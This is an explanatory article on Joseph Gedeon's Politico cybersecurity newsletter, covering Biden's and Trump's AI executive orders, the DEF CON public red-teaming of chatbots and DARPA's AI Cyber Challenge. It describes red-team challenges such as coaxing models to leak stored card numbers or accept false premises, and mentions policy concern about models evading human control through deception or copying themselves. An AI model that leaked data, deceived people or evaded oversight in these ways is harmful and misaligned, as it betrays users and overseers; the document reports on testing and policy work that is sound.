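# Joseph Gedeon's Politico reporting on AI and cybersecurity

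## Joseph Gedeon and Politico's cybersecurity newsletter

Joseph Gedeon wrote the cybersecurity newsletter for Politico, a news organisation that covers politics and policy in Washington, from June 2023 to November 2024. Generative AI, which produces text, code, images or sound on request, was still new to most US officials when he began. OpenAI had released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made the technology famous, in November 2022. By the time he left, President Biden had signed an executive order on AI, and the country had held a presidential election that many people expected AI to damage. Gedeon and several colleagues covered both, mostly in short items and mostly by reporting what officials, companies and researchers told them.

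Gedeon's background was in disinformation and politics more than in computer security. According to a short biography published by the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, Gedeon started out in the Middle East and later reported from Canada, the United Nations and across the United States. Before joining Politico, Gedeon covered misinformation and politics for the Associated Press, and criminal justice for the New York public radio station WNYC and its news site, Gothamist. WNYC's *Joseph Gedeon*, a list of radio segments, includes subjects as varied as the antitrust case against Facebook (January 2022) and Canada's plans for its nuclear waste (April 2023).

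Drawing on years at the Associated Press, Gedeon said in an interview with the writers' organisation PEN America, *National security reporter says American journalists could learn from Taiwan*, that the false stories of 2018 looked amateurish beside those of 2024. Gedeon described influence operations, which are covert campaigns, often by a state, to sway public opinion in another country, as a constant barrage, and said the "bot farms" behind them were now "very heavily AI", but gave no figure for how much of the material AI produced. Gedeon called fears about the effect of deepfakes (AI-made sound, images or video that pass for a real person) on the election "both legit and overblown". Later research gives more support to "overblown". *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) concluded that the outsized effects people had predicted for 2024 did not happen.

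John Sakellariadis wrote the newsletter before Gedeon. On June 12, 2023, Sakellariadis signed off in *House bill charts alternative path for water sector* (2023), announcing a move to another cybersecurity job at Politico and naming Gedeon as successor. Gedeon began a first full week on the newsletter two weeks later with *Wagner and the troll factories* (2023). The lead item, which was close to the old beat, concerned Yevgeny Prigozhin, the Russian mercenary leader whose mutiny had just collapsed, and his business empire's "troll factories", which spread Russian propaganda. Andrei Soldatov, an expelled Russian journalist, told Gedeon that perhaps nothing would change, since Prigozhin still had the money.

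The last Monday issue under Gedeon's byline came out on November 18, 2024. A week later, his colleague Maggie Miller (2024) told readers in *China is everywhere all at once* that "Joseph has flown the nest" and that she and Sakellariadis would take turns writing the newsletter until Politico found a new author.

### How an issue is built

Every issue follows much the same plan, and Gedeon's *Cyber is in the air (all week)* (2024), from September 16, has every part of it. One sentence under the label "Driving the day" announces the main story. A greeting with a joke follows, in this case about scammers who pretend to want a used dog carrier, and then a request for tips. An agenda lists the day's speeches and panels. The speakers scheduled for that afternoon included Jen Easterly, then director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland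 Security that helps defend civilian networks.

The lead item was a guide to the week's conferences and Senate hearings. Shorter items followed under headings such as "Election Security" and "The International Scene", each split into passages of a few sentences with labels such as "The ask", "By the numbers" and "Red flags raised". A joke post from social media came next, followed by "Quick Bytes", a handful of links to other outlets' stories with a line or two on each.

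Only part of this is Gedeon's own reporting. The item on emails that an election-denial group had sent to local officials was based on work by Rolling Stone and American Doom, and the item on TikTok's court case referred readers to Christine Mui's article for Politico. Gedeon also broke news in the newsletter. In *This week's cyber hearings are next year's battles* (2024), he cited an internal notice about a breach at the Library of Congress, in which attackers had read months of emails between congressional offices and library staff.

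Colleagues also wrote or reported whole items under Gedeon's byline. *The problem with Starlink in Gaza* (2023) credits Sakellariadis, with the words "John writes in", for an item on a pledge by governments not to pay ransoms to hackers. *AI seeps into international democracy conference* (2023) draws on Miller's weekend at the Halifax International Security Forum in Canada. Other issues credit reporters from outside the regular team at the top, including Daniel Lippman in *Gallagher's farewell tour* (2024) and Daniella Cheslow in *Rep. Himes warns of 'asymmetrical warfare' ahead of NATO* (2024). Heidi Vogt was the editor for most of the period. By late October 2024, Rosie Perper had replaced her in the list of contacts at the foot of the email.

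Companies that sold security products sponsored some issues. SentinelOne advertised at several points in the emails of June 12 and June 26, 2023. Its last advertisement, below the sign-off, offered federal agencies "AI-powered cybersecurity protection". None of the news items in those issues mentions the company.

### What a short item can hold

The September 2024 issue has a typical AI item, "UN's AI playbook". In fewer than 200 words, it previews a report on AI governance that a United Nations advisory body was to publish that Thursday. Gedeon writes that 38 policy experts produced the report over a year, and that it would cover gaps in the existing rules, institutions that might fill them, and advice on involving companies and civil society. He quotes only Vilas Dhar, a foundation president who sat on the advisory body, who said the report would show "why there is a case for global AI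 governance".

The only person who judges the report in the item is one of the people behind it. Gedeon quotes no government and no one who thinks global rules are unwise or unworkable. Gedeon also does not name any of the gaps or say whether the body had any power to close them. The item mentions "wide-ranging implications for cybersecurity" but does not explain them, although cybersecurity is the newsletter's subject. The word "landmark" is Gedeon's own, though the report was not yet public. None of this makes the item wrong. A preview of this length can do little more than tell readers what is coming on Thursday and why the people behind it think it matters, but it should not be read as an assessment.

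The item on AI fraud in the November 18 issue is even thinner, since it quotes nobody. Gedeon used the witness list for a Senate hearing to make a fair guess that Democrats were building a case for stronger consumer protection. The witnesses included the mother of a deepfake victim, AI ethics researchers and the leadership of Truepic, a company that authenticates images. The item also presents "the summer's wave of AI-generated campaign disinformation" as fact, without a source or a number.

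Longer items are better balanced. In *Cyber's next chapter this election* (2024), Gedeon described the Global Engagement Center, a State Department office that exposed Russian influence operations abroad and was about to lose its legal mandate. Two unnamed Western officials praised its work. A separate passage covered House Republicans, who accused the center of helping to censor conservatives, and quoted Michael McCaul, the committee chair who was pressing the department for answers. The item condensed a full article that Gedeon had written for Politico, so he already had the opposing view. Most AI items in the Monday issues were not based on a full article, or were based on one by somebody else.

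### The free issue and the paid ones

The newsletter has two names because it has two editions. The editor's note on *A look at the two parties' cyber platforms*, an issue by an earlier author (Geller, 2020), describes *Weekly Cybersecurity* as the weekly version of *Morning Cybersecurity*, a daily newsletter for subscribers to Politico Pro, the company's paid policy service. Anyone could sign up for the weekly edition, which was emailed on Mondays and still carried the greeting "welcome to Morning Cybersecurity". Gedeon usually shortened the name to "MC", as in "Dhar tells MC".

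The public record therefore contains about one issue in five, and the sample is not random because these are all Monday issues. A Monday email looks back on the weekend and ahead to the week's hearings and conferences, so it favours previews. News that broke on a Tuesday and was stale by Friday may never have appeared in it. Some of the free items also drew on reporting for subscribers. Miller, for example, writing about a Chinese hack of telephone companies, pointed to a story that Sakellariadis had published "for Pros". Gedeon may well have covered an AI development missing from a Monday issue later that week.

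Most of the Monday issues that are still easy to find are copies of the emails on public blogs. AI is a small part of many of them. Gedeon wrote *Hackers take their talents to space* (2023) after a weekend at DEF CON, the hacker conference in Las Vegas, and led with a contest to take control of a satellite. That spring, before Gedeon took over, Sakellariadis had given AI far more room in *How hackers are saving AI* (2023).

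| Issue | Author | What it has on AI |
|---|---|---|
| May 1, 2023 | Sakellariadis | Lead item on why security experts took up AI |
| June 12, 2023 | Sakellariadis | A link to a story on OpenAI's Sam Altman and China |
| June 26, 2023 | Gedeon | A link to a story on AI in elections |
| August 14, 2023 | Gedeon | A joke about "AI overlords" and a link on the coming executive order |
| October 30, 2023 | Gedeon | An item on the draft executive order |
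| November 20, 2023 | Gedeon | Lead item on AI at the Halifax forum |
| September 16, 2024 | Gedeon | The UN item and a preview of Politico's AI summit |
| October 28, 2024 | Gedeon | A deepfake workshop in the agenda and a mention of a bill on AI disinformation |
| November 18, 2024 | Gedeon | The item on AI fraud |

### Why cyber officials took up AI

In late April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, Sakellariadis spent a week at the RSA security conference in San Francisco asking people about AI. Cybersecurity officials had largely decided that some of the work on large language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) was theirs, while the rest of Washington was still working out what to do and whose job it was. Sakellariadis asked Kemba Walden, the acting national cyber director at the White House, whether AI's small role in the new national cybersecurity strategy was a glaring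 omission. Walden replied that AI consists of data, processing power and algorithms, and listed the sections of the strategy that would protect each one.

Rob Joyce, who ran the National Security Agency's cybersecurity directorate, called AI an "accelerant" with economic and military uses and was "very concerned" that rivals would steal the technology from American companies. The agency was already helping those companies protect themselves. His argument is the most conventional in the piece and perhaps the strongest, because an agency that already guards valuable secrets from China doesn't need a new theory of AI to guard AI companies' secrets.

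Others at the conference thought the skills carried over. Royal Hansen, a vice president at Google, saw computer security and AI safety as parts of one problem, making sure "things do what they're supposed to do". Sven Cattell, who ran DEF CON's AI group, said that hackers who had learned some AI made better AI security researchers than AI experts who had tried to teach themselves hacking. Cattell was referring to AI red-teaming, which means testing an AI system by deliberately trying to make it fail or misbehave. Cattell was in effect recommending fellow hackers for the work, and Sakellariadis quoted no AI researcher from outside the security world who might have explained how the two fields differ. Someone can usually fix a bug in ordinary software by correcting a line of code, but there is often no such line to correct when a chatbot gives dangerous advice. Sakellariadis was somewhat skeptical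 of the security industry as a whole, and wrote that AI had already "supercharged the industry's snake-oil problem" on the exhibition floor.

Officials also worried about what attackers would do with the new tools. An everyday example is phishing, in which criminals or spies send messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money, or into opening harmful files. Clumsy English used to give many of these messages away, but a chatbot can write them in fluent English. By October 2023, Gedeon was describing a Washington "increasingly concerned" about two larger dangers, powerful new cyber weapons and deepfakes before the 2024 elections. He also raised the safety of critical infrastructure, the services whose failure would endanger the public, such as hospitals, gas pipelines and the electric grid. Using AI to run part of such a system may create new ways for it to fail and for attackers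 to get in. Gedeon found all of these worries in a draft of more than 100 pages that Politico had obtained, and he summarised it on October 30, the day Biden signed the executive order.

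## The security provisions of Biden's 2023 AI executive order

Gedeon summarised the draft in "It's AI time", the second item in an issue that led with internet access in Gaza. He had fewer than 400 words for more than 100 pages, so he picked out what "sticks out to us". He credited the draft to Politico without naming the reporter who obtained it. The final text appeared two days later in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Any differences between the item and that text may come from late edits to the draft rather than mistakes by Gedeon.

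An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. Companies have to comply only where a law lets an agency bind them. Most of the provisions in the item therefore began a longer process, in which a department had to write a rule, guideline or report by a deadline.

Gedeon presented the order as a response to fears of new cyber weapons and of deepfakes before the elections, but none of the provisions he listed deals with deepfakes. The order did have a section on AI-made content. According to *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024), it required Commerce to report on ways of authenticating and labelling such content, after which agencies would get guidance on labelling their own. Those labels might help someone check a government video, but they would do little about fake videos from a campaign or a foreign troll farm.

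### Reports from AI developers

Under the label "Cyber weapons", Gedeon wrote that companies whose models could serve malicious purposes or had access to sensitive data would have to report regularly to the Commerce Department on how they protected their technology from "espionage or digital subversion". He described the reports correctly but defined the companies too broadly, since almost any capable chatbot can serve a malicious purpose.

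The signed order covered developers of "dual-use foundation models". These models had to have at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and be usable for a wide range of tasks. They also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. The examples were helping non-experts make biological and other weapons of mass destruction, automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and evading human control through deception. The example about software flaws justifies Gedeon's label, though he did not explain the connection.

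Until Commerce wrote its own criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations. No publicly known model had been trained with that many when Biden signed the order. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Neither threshold depended on access to sensitive data.

Gedeon's most important omission is the safety tests. Companies also had to give the government the results of their AI red-teaming, including any tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons, find software flaws or copy itself. A reader of the item would learn that the government wanted to know how well companies guarded their models, but not that it also wanted to know what the models could do.

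Gedeon also left out the requirement that owners of large computing clusters report where their clusters were and how powerful they were. The threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, a cluster of that size would take about eleven and a half days to perform the number of operations that made a model reportable.

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents some control over industry, to compel these reports. The White House said in January 2024 that Commerce had used the Act to make developers of the most powerful systems report, including on their safety tests. Commerce published its proposal for a permanent system, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), more than ten months after the signing. Companies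 would have had to report every quarter, according to the law firm Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. Commerce had not finalized the rule when Biden left office.

### Notices from cloud providers

Gedeon also reported that large cloud providers would have to tell the federal government whenever a foreign customer rented their servers to train a large model. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to propose regulations requiring such reports, but did not impose the requirement itself. The Federal Register text also limits the reports to models with capabilities that could be useful in malicious cyber activity. Gedeon's shorter version was close in practice, because the temporary test for such capabilities measured only the computing power used in training and the size of the cluster, so a large model would have qualified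 whatever its purpose.

Gedeon did not mention resellers. Providers would have had to stop dealing with foreign resellers that did not pass on the same information, because a foreign customer could otherwise avoid notice by renting American servers through them. A second set of rules would have made resellers check their customers' identities.

Commerce proposed the cloud rule in January 2024, roughly on time. The Bureau of Industry and Security compared its identity checks to existing "Know Your Customer" rules in other industries. The law firm Wilson Sonsini noted in *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order* that Commerce could also use the new powers to block or restrict some customers. The firm expected the rule to cover a fairly narrow set of companies, such as the best-known cloud providers and some data center operators. That fits Gedeon's description of the providers as "large",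 a word the order does not use for them. This rule, too, was still a proposal in January 2025.

### Hospitals, pipelines and the grid

Gedeon wrote that the order "paves the way for new federal cybersecurity regulation" of critical infrastructure. This was the item's most useful judgement, because the route to regulation is easy to miss in the order's text. Regulators had 90 days to assess how AI might make their sectors more vulnerable to failures and attacks. Homeland Security had 180 days from the signing to incorporate the National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) voluntary framework for managing AI risks into safety guidelines for operators. After that, White House officials had 240 days to coordinate agencies' steps to make some or all of the guidelines compulsory.

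Gedeon reported the three-month deadline and the guidelines accurately. He left out that agencies had to repeat their assessments every year and that the Treasury had to publish advice for banks. He also left out that the order only "encouraged" independent regulatory agencies to take part. One of these agencies is the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which approves the cybersecurity standards for the electric grid, one of Gedeon's three examples.

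The early steps happened roughly on schedule. The White House said in January 2024 that nine agencies had submitted their assessments. The Treasury published its report in March. Homeland Security issued the guidelines in late April, sorting the dangers into attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in how people design or install those systems. The deadline for steps toward mandatory rules fell in the last week of December 2024, and the guidelines were still voluntary when a new president took office less than a month later.

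### The advisory board and the pilots

The advisory committee in the item became the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board. Gedeon described its membership and purpose accurately. He also said it should be running in early 2024, but the signed provision sets no date. Homeland Security named the 22 members in April 2024, among them the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia. In November the department published a framework, developed with the board, on how cloud companies, AI developers and infrastructure operators should divide responsibility for safety. The framework was also voluntary. The department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees in January 2025.

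Gedeon's description of the pilot projects was almost exact. The order gave the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security 180 days to test AI, including large language models, for finding and fixing flaws in government software. Defense covered national security systems and Homeland Security covered the rest, and each had to report its findings within 270 days. CISA, which ran the civilian pilot, reported in July 2024 that the AI tools worked best as a supplement to existing ones, and that training analysts to use them could take a lot of time for little gain. That was a fair assessment of the tools of early 2024, but it was soon out of date. By June 2026 the White House was worried that models were too good at finding flaws.

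### Three objections

Brookings' *How the White House's AI Executive Order could increase U.S. cyber vulnerabilities* (2023) raised an objection to the reporting rules that Gedeon's item had not. It argued that collecting the reports would itself be dangerous. A spy who stole the government's file on how each company protects its models would have a guide to breaking in, and a list of the largest computing clusters would give an enemy a list of targets. The article compared the companies to a jewelry store that is safe partly because thieves do not know all its defenses. As evidence that governments lose sensitive data, it cited the theft of personnel records from a federal agency in the 2010s and a breach in Maine that exposed the data of about 1.3 million people.

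The order's text supports Brookings's premise. Companies had to describe their "physical and cybersecurity measures", and section 4.2, which set up the reports, has no rules on how Commerce should store them. The conclusion is weaker, because a well-designed defense should hold even when the attacker knows how it works, and a very large data center is hard to hide. Brookings also saw "no inherent need" for the government to have the information, but did not consider that officials can hardly warn a company about weak defenses they know nothing about. Its practical advice, that Commerce ask only for general descriptions, was better, and the order allowed this because it did not fix the level of detail.

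R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, gave a more mixed assessment. It welcomed the pilots and trusted NIST to write good testing standards, provided they stayed voluntary. It was wary of using an emergency law to demand information from AI companies, and asked who would have to report, what the penalties would be and who would see the data. The order's computing thresholds had already settled who would have to report, but Section 4.2 doesn't cover penalties or access to the data. R Street also worried that deadlines of 90 to 240 days would lead to hasty decisions, but Commerce moved too slowly on the developers' reporting rule and ran out of time.

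The day after the signing, Politico's technology newsletter, Digital Future Daily, interviewed Gregory Falco, a Cornell professor who chaired a group writing cybersecurity standards for space systems. In the interview, *The future of AIs fighting AIs is already here*, Falco called the order's security provisions "pseudo-ambiguous" and said officials write vaguely about cybersecurity because they "don't have the answer". He said engineers then have to work out what the policy means, which "causes a bit of a mess". He also thought policymakers rarely reach developers outside Washington.

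This is hard to reconcile with the reporting rules, which specify the number of operations and even the speed of the network connecting a cluster's machines. If anything, those rules show that precise language can also be unclear. Brookings asked whether a company that does five test runs before the final one should count all six, and noted that chips differ in how many operations they need to multiply two numbers. Falco has a better case on critical infrastructure. Homeland Security was to add NIST's framework to "relevant" guidelines "as appropriate", which gives an engineer at a water plant no guidance. Biden was leaving the details to agencies with more technical staff, which is a reasonable way to write an order, but developers had to wait for the part that concerned them.

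### CISA's share of the work

CISA's director had to coordinate the agencies' assessments of risks that cut across sectors. On November 14, 2023, two weeks after Biden signed the order, CISA published a roadmap with five lines of work: using AI in its own operations, helping to make AI systems secure, protecting critical infrastructure from malicious uses of AI, working with other agencies and foreign governments, and training its staff. The roadmap put no duties on companies.

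On December 12, a House Homeland Security subcommittee held a hearing on the agency's role. The four witnesses came from IBM, the data storage company Hitachi Vantara, and the security companies Protect AI and SentinelOne. SentinelOne had advertised in Gedeon's newsletter that June. Ian Swanson, who ran Protect AI, called for each AI system to have a "bill of materials," a list of the components and data used to build it, which buyers could check for known flaws. The idea has merit, and companies like Swanson's would also have profited from it.

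The roadmap and the hearing both fell on a Tuesday, and no Monday item by Gedeon on either is easy to find.

### Revocation and the order of June 2026

A note in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* records that President Trump revoked Biden's order through Executive Order 14148 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The order behind Commerce's two unfinished rules was no longer in force. Three days later, Trump signed another order telling officials to review every policy, rule and other action that agencies had taken under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025).

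For over a year, Trump's policy was mainly to remove obstacles to AI. Then in April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system. In *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, traced Trump's June 2 executive order to that announcement. Trump had pulled an earlier version in May, on the day he planned to sign it, after technology executives objected. The order appeared in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) and addresses some of the same issues as Biden's.

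| | Biden, October 2023 | Trump, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those above a published limit on computing power, until Commerce chose other criteria | Those above a classified threshold of hacking ability |
| What developers provide | Reports on training, security and red-team tests | Access to the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it |
| Duty to take part | Yes | No |
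| Foreign cloud customers | Providers to report large training runs | No provision |
| Finding software flaws | Two pilots on government systems | A clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators |
| Infrastructure operators | Guidelines, with steps to make them compulsory | Help in getting security tools, including AI models |

The earlier draft gave the government 90 days of early access. Smalley's *CISA directive for AI executive order to be released this week* described the 30 days as running up to a model's public release, but the signed text places them before its release to other trusted partners, which may come earlier. Government testers would see the model itself, so they would not have to rely on the company's account of it. Trump's version goes further than Biden's in that respect, although a developer can refuse.

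The two orders also choose models differently. Biden's used computing power, which is a rough guide to danger because a small, efficient model may be better at hacking than a large one. For this reason, NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* called the benchmark in Trump's order a "sturdier foundation" for reviewing models than Biden's order. That overstates the contrast a little, because Biden had also told NIST to start work on benchmarks for dangerous abilities, including in cybersecurity. A drawback of Trump's classified threshold is that a company has to ask the government whether it has crossed it, and the director of the National Security Agency decides, whereas a company could work out for itself whether it had crossed Biden's.

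Trump gave CISA 30 days to issue directives, binding on federal agencies but not private companies, to speed up the protection of civilian federal systems. Smalley quoted the agency's acting director, Nick Andersen, on the scale of that job: "We have end of life limited service devices that are operating within our environments". CISA was also to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools. The clearinghouse has a similar aim to the 2023 pilots but a much wider scope, since it coordinates the search for flaws, and the repairs, across industry as well as government. Trump put the Treasury in charge, which CSIS questioned because most of the government's cyber experts work elsewhere. On July 15 the White House announced a group with much the same purpose. It would bring AI developers and providers of essential services together to share information on vulnerabilities,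 according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

CSIS doubted that the model reviews would change much, as the main developers had already agreed to let Commerce test their models before release. The order rules out any compulsory licence, and Just Security pointed out that Trump had cited no law that could support one, whereas Biden had cited the Defense Production Act. Events soon made it doubtful that cooperation was voluntary. Ten days after the signing, and three days after Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model, the government issued a directive restricting access to the company's models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* linked the directive partly to a dispute over a security flaw that adversaries might exploit. Commerce had used export controls, which do not depend on the June order, and the public lost access to both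 Fable and Mythos. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argued that these steps amount to licensing without a law, and that Biden's rules for AI and cloud companies were small by comparison. Conner accepted that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The center is a liberal advocacy group that often opposes Trump, but the comparison is fair because Biden's reporting rules did not let officials hold back a model, while OpenAI waited until July for what Axios called a "green light".

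An official told reporters in August that the voluntary framework was ready, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. A month later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not published it. It was still secret on October 13, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders could not find out, including which models the framework covers and who may read it.

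## Hackers, AI models and AI defenses

Gedeon attended DEF CON in Las Vegas eleven weeks before Biden signed the order. Thousands of people had come to try to break the leading chatbots with the White House's approval, but his issue of August 14, 2023, written just after the conference, doesn't mention that effort. Gedeon led with mHACKeroni, an Italian team that won $50,000 in a contest to seize control of a satellite, the first such contest to use a satellite already in orbit. He also sat in while hackers marked up a CISA draft on making technology companies responsible for the security of what they sell.

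AI comes up three times in the issue. The organizer of a tin foil hat contest joked that "we have our AI overlords coming to get us", the issue linked to a CyberScoop story that the White House was hurrying its executive order, and Politico advertised its own AI summit.

The omission is easier to understand because another Politico reporter was covering the chatbots. Mohar Chatterjee interviewed Austin Carson, one of the organizers, for the Politico podcast episode *The hackers backed by the White House*, and then wrote Politico's story on the event. That story quoted Michael Sellitto, a policy official at the AI company Anthropic, as saying that governments now took part in the Las Vegas conferences "in a really significant way", according to CNAS, a Washington think tank.

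### The public test of chatbots

Axios (2023) reported on August 11 that the White House had announced its support in May and helped design the test. Eight companies supplied models: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* counted nine because it included Microsoft, which the organizers listed separately as a participant.

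*More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, the organizers' press release on Business Wire, reports that 2,244 people took part over two and a half days. Each had 50 minutes at a laptop to attempt as many of 21 challenges as possible, without knowing whose model was answering. Some challenges were about security, such as getting a model to reveal a stored credit card number. Many others involved getting a model to give false or bigoted answers, including wrong arithmetic, made-up places and claims that one group of people is worth less than another. Contestants submitted the answers they thought were bad enough to earn points, and judges scored them.

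The organizers published their findings in April 2024. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* gave the share of submissions that the judges accepted:

| What contestants tried to get | Submissions accepted |
|---|---|
| Wrong mathematics | 76% |
| False geography | 61% |
| Hidden card numbers or administrator access | More than half |
| False legal information | 45% |
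| Overcorrection, such as praise for a minority group but not for a majority | 40% |
| A claim that some people are less valuable | 24% |
| Excuses for human rights violations | 20% |

Contestants chose which attempts to submit, sending in 2,702 from more than 17,000 conversations. The 76 percent therefore measures how often a judge agreed that the mathematics was wrong, and an ordinary user would meet such errors much less often. The results also combine very different products. According to the organizers' report, quoted at length in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied whole systems with extra layers of protection. The data did not label the companies, so nobody could use it to choose a safer chatbot.

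The more useful finding was that chatbots often accepted a false statement in a question and built on it. Qatar is not a significant iron producer, but when a contestant asked about the effects of it being the world's biggest, the model wrote about the country's "large reserves of high-quality iron ore". Rumman Chowdhury, who helped organize the event and write the report, concluded that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate attacks and more about chatbots confirming what users already believe. Google and Cohere, which supplied some of the models, also had staff among the report's authors, who said they had worked independently.

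### Whether policymakers relied on it too much

Biden's order required developers to include red-team results in their reports, and Axios (2023) quoted three critics the day after the signing. Brian J. Chen of Data & Society, a research institute, said red-teaming had the effect of "side-lining other necessary AI accountability mechanisms", such as formal assessments of an algorithm's effects on people. His colleague Ranjit Singh said that red teams work well when someone has defined the problem, but that nobody had settled what the models should be allowed to share. David Brumley, a Carnegie Mellon professor who also ran a security testing company, wanted more attention on the data and algorithms behind the models' answers.

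Singh's point had already come up in Las Vegas. One contestant got a model to rate doctors above other professions, and the judges could not agree on whether this was a failure. "Red teaming as it applies to LLMs is super poorly defined," Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant, Cohere's head of safety, told CyberScoop. Someone testing a chatbot for bias may first have to argue about what bias is, unlike a tester who breaks into a bank's network and knows the break-in succeeded.

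Axios itself replied that the order also addressed broader safety problems, although it was unclear how agencies would carry those parts out. The event's organizers also said public red-teaming did not replace other measures, according to *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024). Heather Frase, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), had told Politico before the event that it would be valuable "but it is not sufficient", according to CSET's *An AI reckoning coming in August*.

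The reply answers only part of Chen's objection. The order covered discrimination and privacy, but mostly through instructions to agencies. It required only reporting from developers themselves, and the red-team results were the part of those reports that dealt with how a model behaves. Chen was right that red-teaming had become the main check on the models themselves, but that was not a reason for officials to ask for less of it, since they had few other ways to learn what an unreleased model could do. DEF CON's organizers responded to some of the methodological complaints. They used a single model in 2024, and CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* called the new focus on process and rigor "a step in the right direction".

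### The AI Cyber Challenge

That same week, at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, launched the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest for AI that could defend software. Gedeon's issue doesn't mention this contest either. Teams built systems that had to find and repair flaws DARPA had planted in large amounts of code, without human help. Brumley's company had won a similar DARPA contest in 2016, before large language models.

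It was unclear whether language models were good enough for the job. In 2024 Zellic, a small company that had won $1 million from DARPA and was one of the semi-finalists, wrote that performance on real code "may be worse than current benchmarks can measure quantitatively". *AI in Cyber and Software Security* (2024), by DFRLab, a research group at the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council, quoted the remark as part of an open debate.

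The final, in August 2025, went better. DARPA said the seven finalists' systems found 54 planted flaws, more than three quarters of the total, and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that DARPA had not planted and produced repairs for 11. The average cost was about $152 a task. Team Atlanta, a group led by Georgia Tech, won the $4 million first prize. A photograph in *Hacker, bodyguard, target* (Goldman, 2025) shows the deputy health secretary congratulating the team. The health department's research agency had joined the contest in 2024 in the hope of protecting hospitals.

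The 18 real flaws are the best answer to Zellic, because DARPA could not have made them easy to find by accident. They also show the drawback of the approach, which is that attackers can use a flaw-finding system as well as defenders can. By July 2026 CISA was scanning government code with Anthropic's Mythos, according to a Reuters report summarized in ThreatBeat's *Cyber Briefing* (2026). Two years earlier, the agency's pilot had found AI tools useful mainly as a supplement.

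### OpenAI's own security

In the November 20, 2023, issue, Gedeon treated OpenAI as a possible victim of hackers. The item, "OpenAI, the lobbyist", came out three days after OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. It reported that the company had registered its first federal lobbyists, which Politico's lobbying newsletter, Politico Influence, had found in a new filing. Tony Samp and Steven Phillips of the law firm DLA Piper had been lobbying for OpenAI since October 2. Samp was the founding director of the Senate's AI working group. Chan Park, who came to OpenAI from Microsoft's lobbying team, started a day later.

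Gedeon suggested that the hiring might have "telegraphed" the move against Altman. But according to the same item, DLA Piper had been helping Altman prepare for a Senate hearing that spring, so hiring the firm to lobby looks more like the next step in his plans than a sign of his removal. OpenAI also took him back within days.

Gedeon covers the security problems in a short paragraph near the end. Several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's "GPT servers" had come to light the week before, days after a denial-of-service attack, which floods a website with traffic until it stops working. In March, a leak had exposed some users' payment details, and OpenAI had taken ChatGPT offline. Gedeon gives no source or figure for any of these and does not describe the vulnerabilities. OpenAI said at the time that the March leak may have affected 1.2 percent of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour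 period.

The three incidents differ in kind. A flood of traffic exposes no data, and the leak came from a bug in OpenAI's software rather than a break-in. None of the incidents involved the theft of a model, which the executive order's rules on protecting models were meant to prevent. Gedeon added "don't get us started on the iris scan", apparently a reference to Worldcoin, an eye-scanning venture that Altman had co-founded separately from OpenAI. The item was still a useful reminder that OpenAI, which was advising Washington on AI safety, had the same security troubles as any fast-growing website.

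### Warnings about phishing and hacking

AI-written phishing was one of the most common worries of the period, but Gedeon's newsletter has no item on it, or on AI-assisted hacking, in either of these 2023 issues or in those of January 22, February 12 and February 20, 2024. *Kremlin disinformation tactics stir new action* (Gedeon, 2024) comes closest, with a passing reference to a survey for the Munich Security Conference that showed a "spike" in leaders' concern about AI-powered threats.

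On January 9, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said that hackers were using AI to write better English to their victims, and that "less capable people" were starting to use it to guide their operations, according to Fordham University's *Hackers Use AI to Improve English, Says NSA Official*. On February 14, Microsoft and OpenAI described how hackers linked to Iran, North Korea, Russia and China were using language models. Microsoft called what it had seen "early-stage, incremental moves", Fortune (2024) reported. The February 20 issue did not mention this, though subscribers may have read about it in the daily edition.

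That issue also links to a report on GoldPickaxe, a malicious phone app that stole bank details in Asia. Gedeon didn't present this as an AI story, but Group-IB, the security company that discovered the app, said the app also collected recordings of victims' faces, which the thieves could turn into deepfakes to get past a bank's identity checks.

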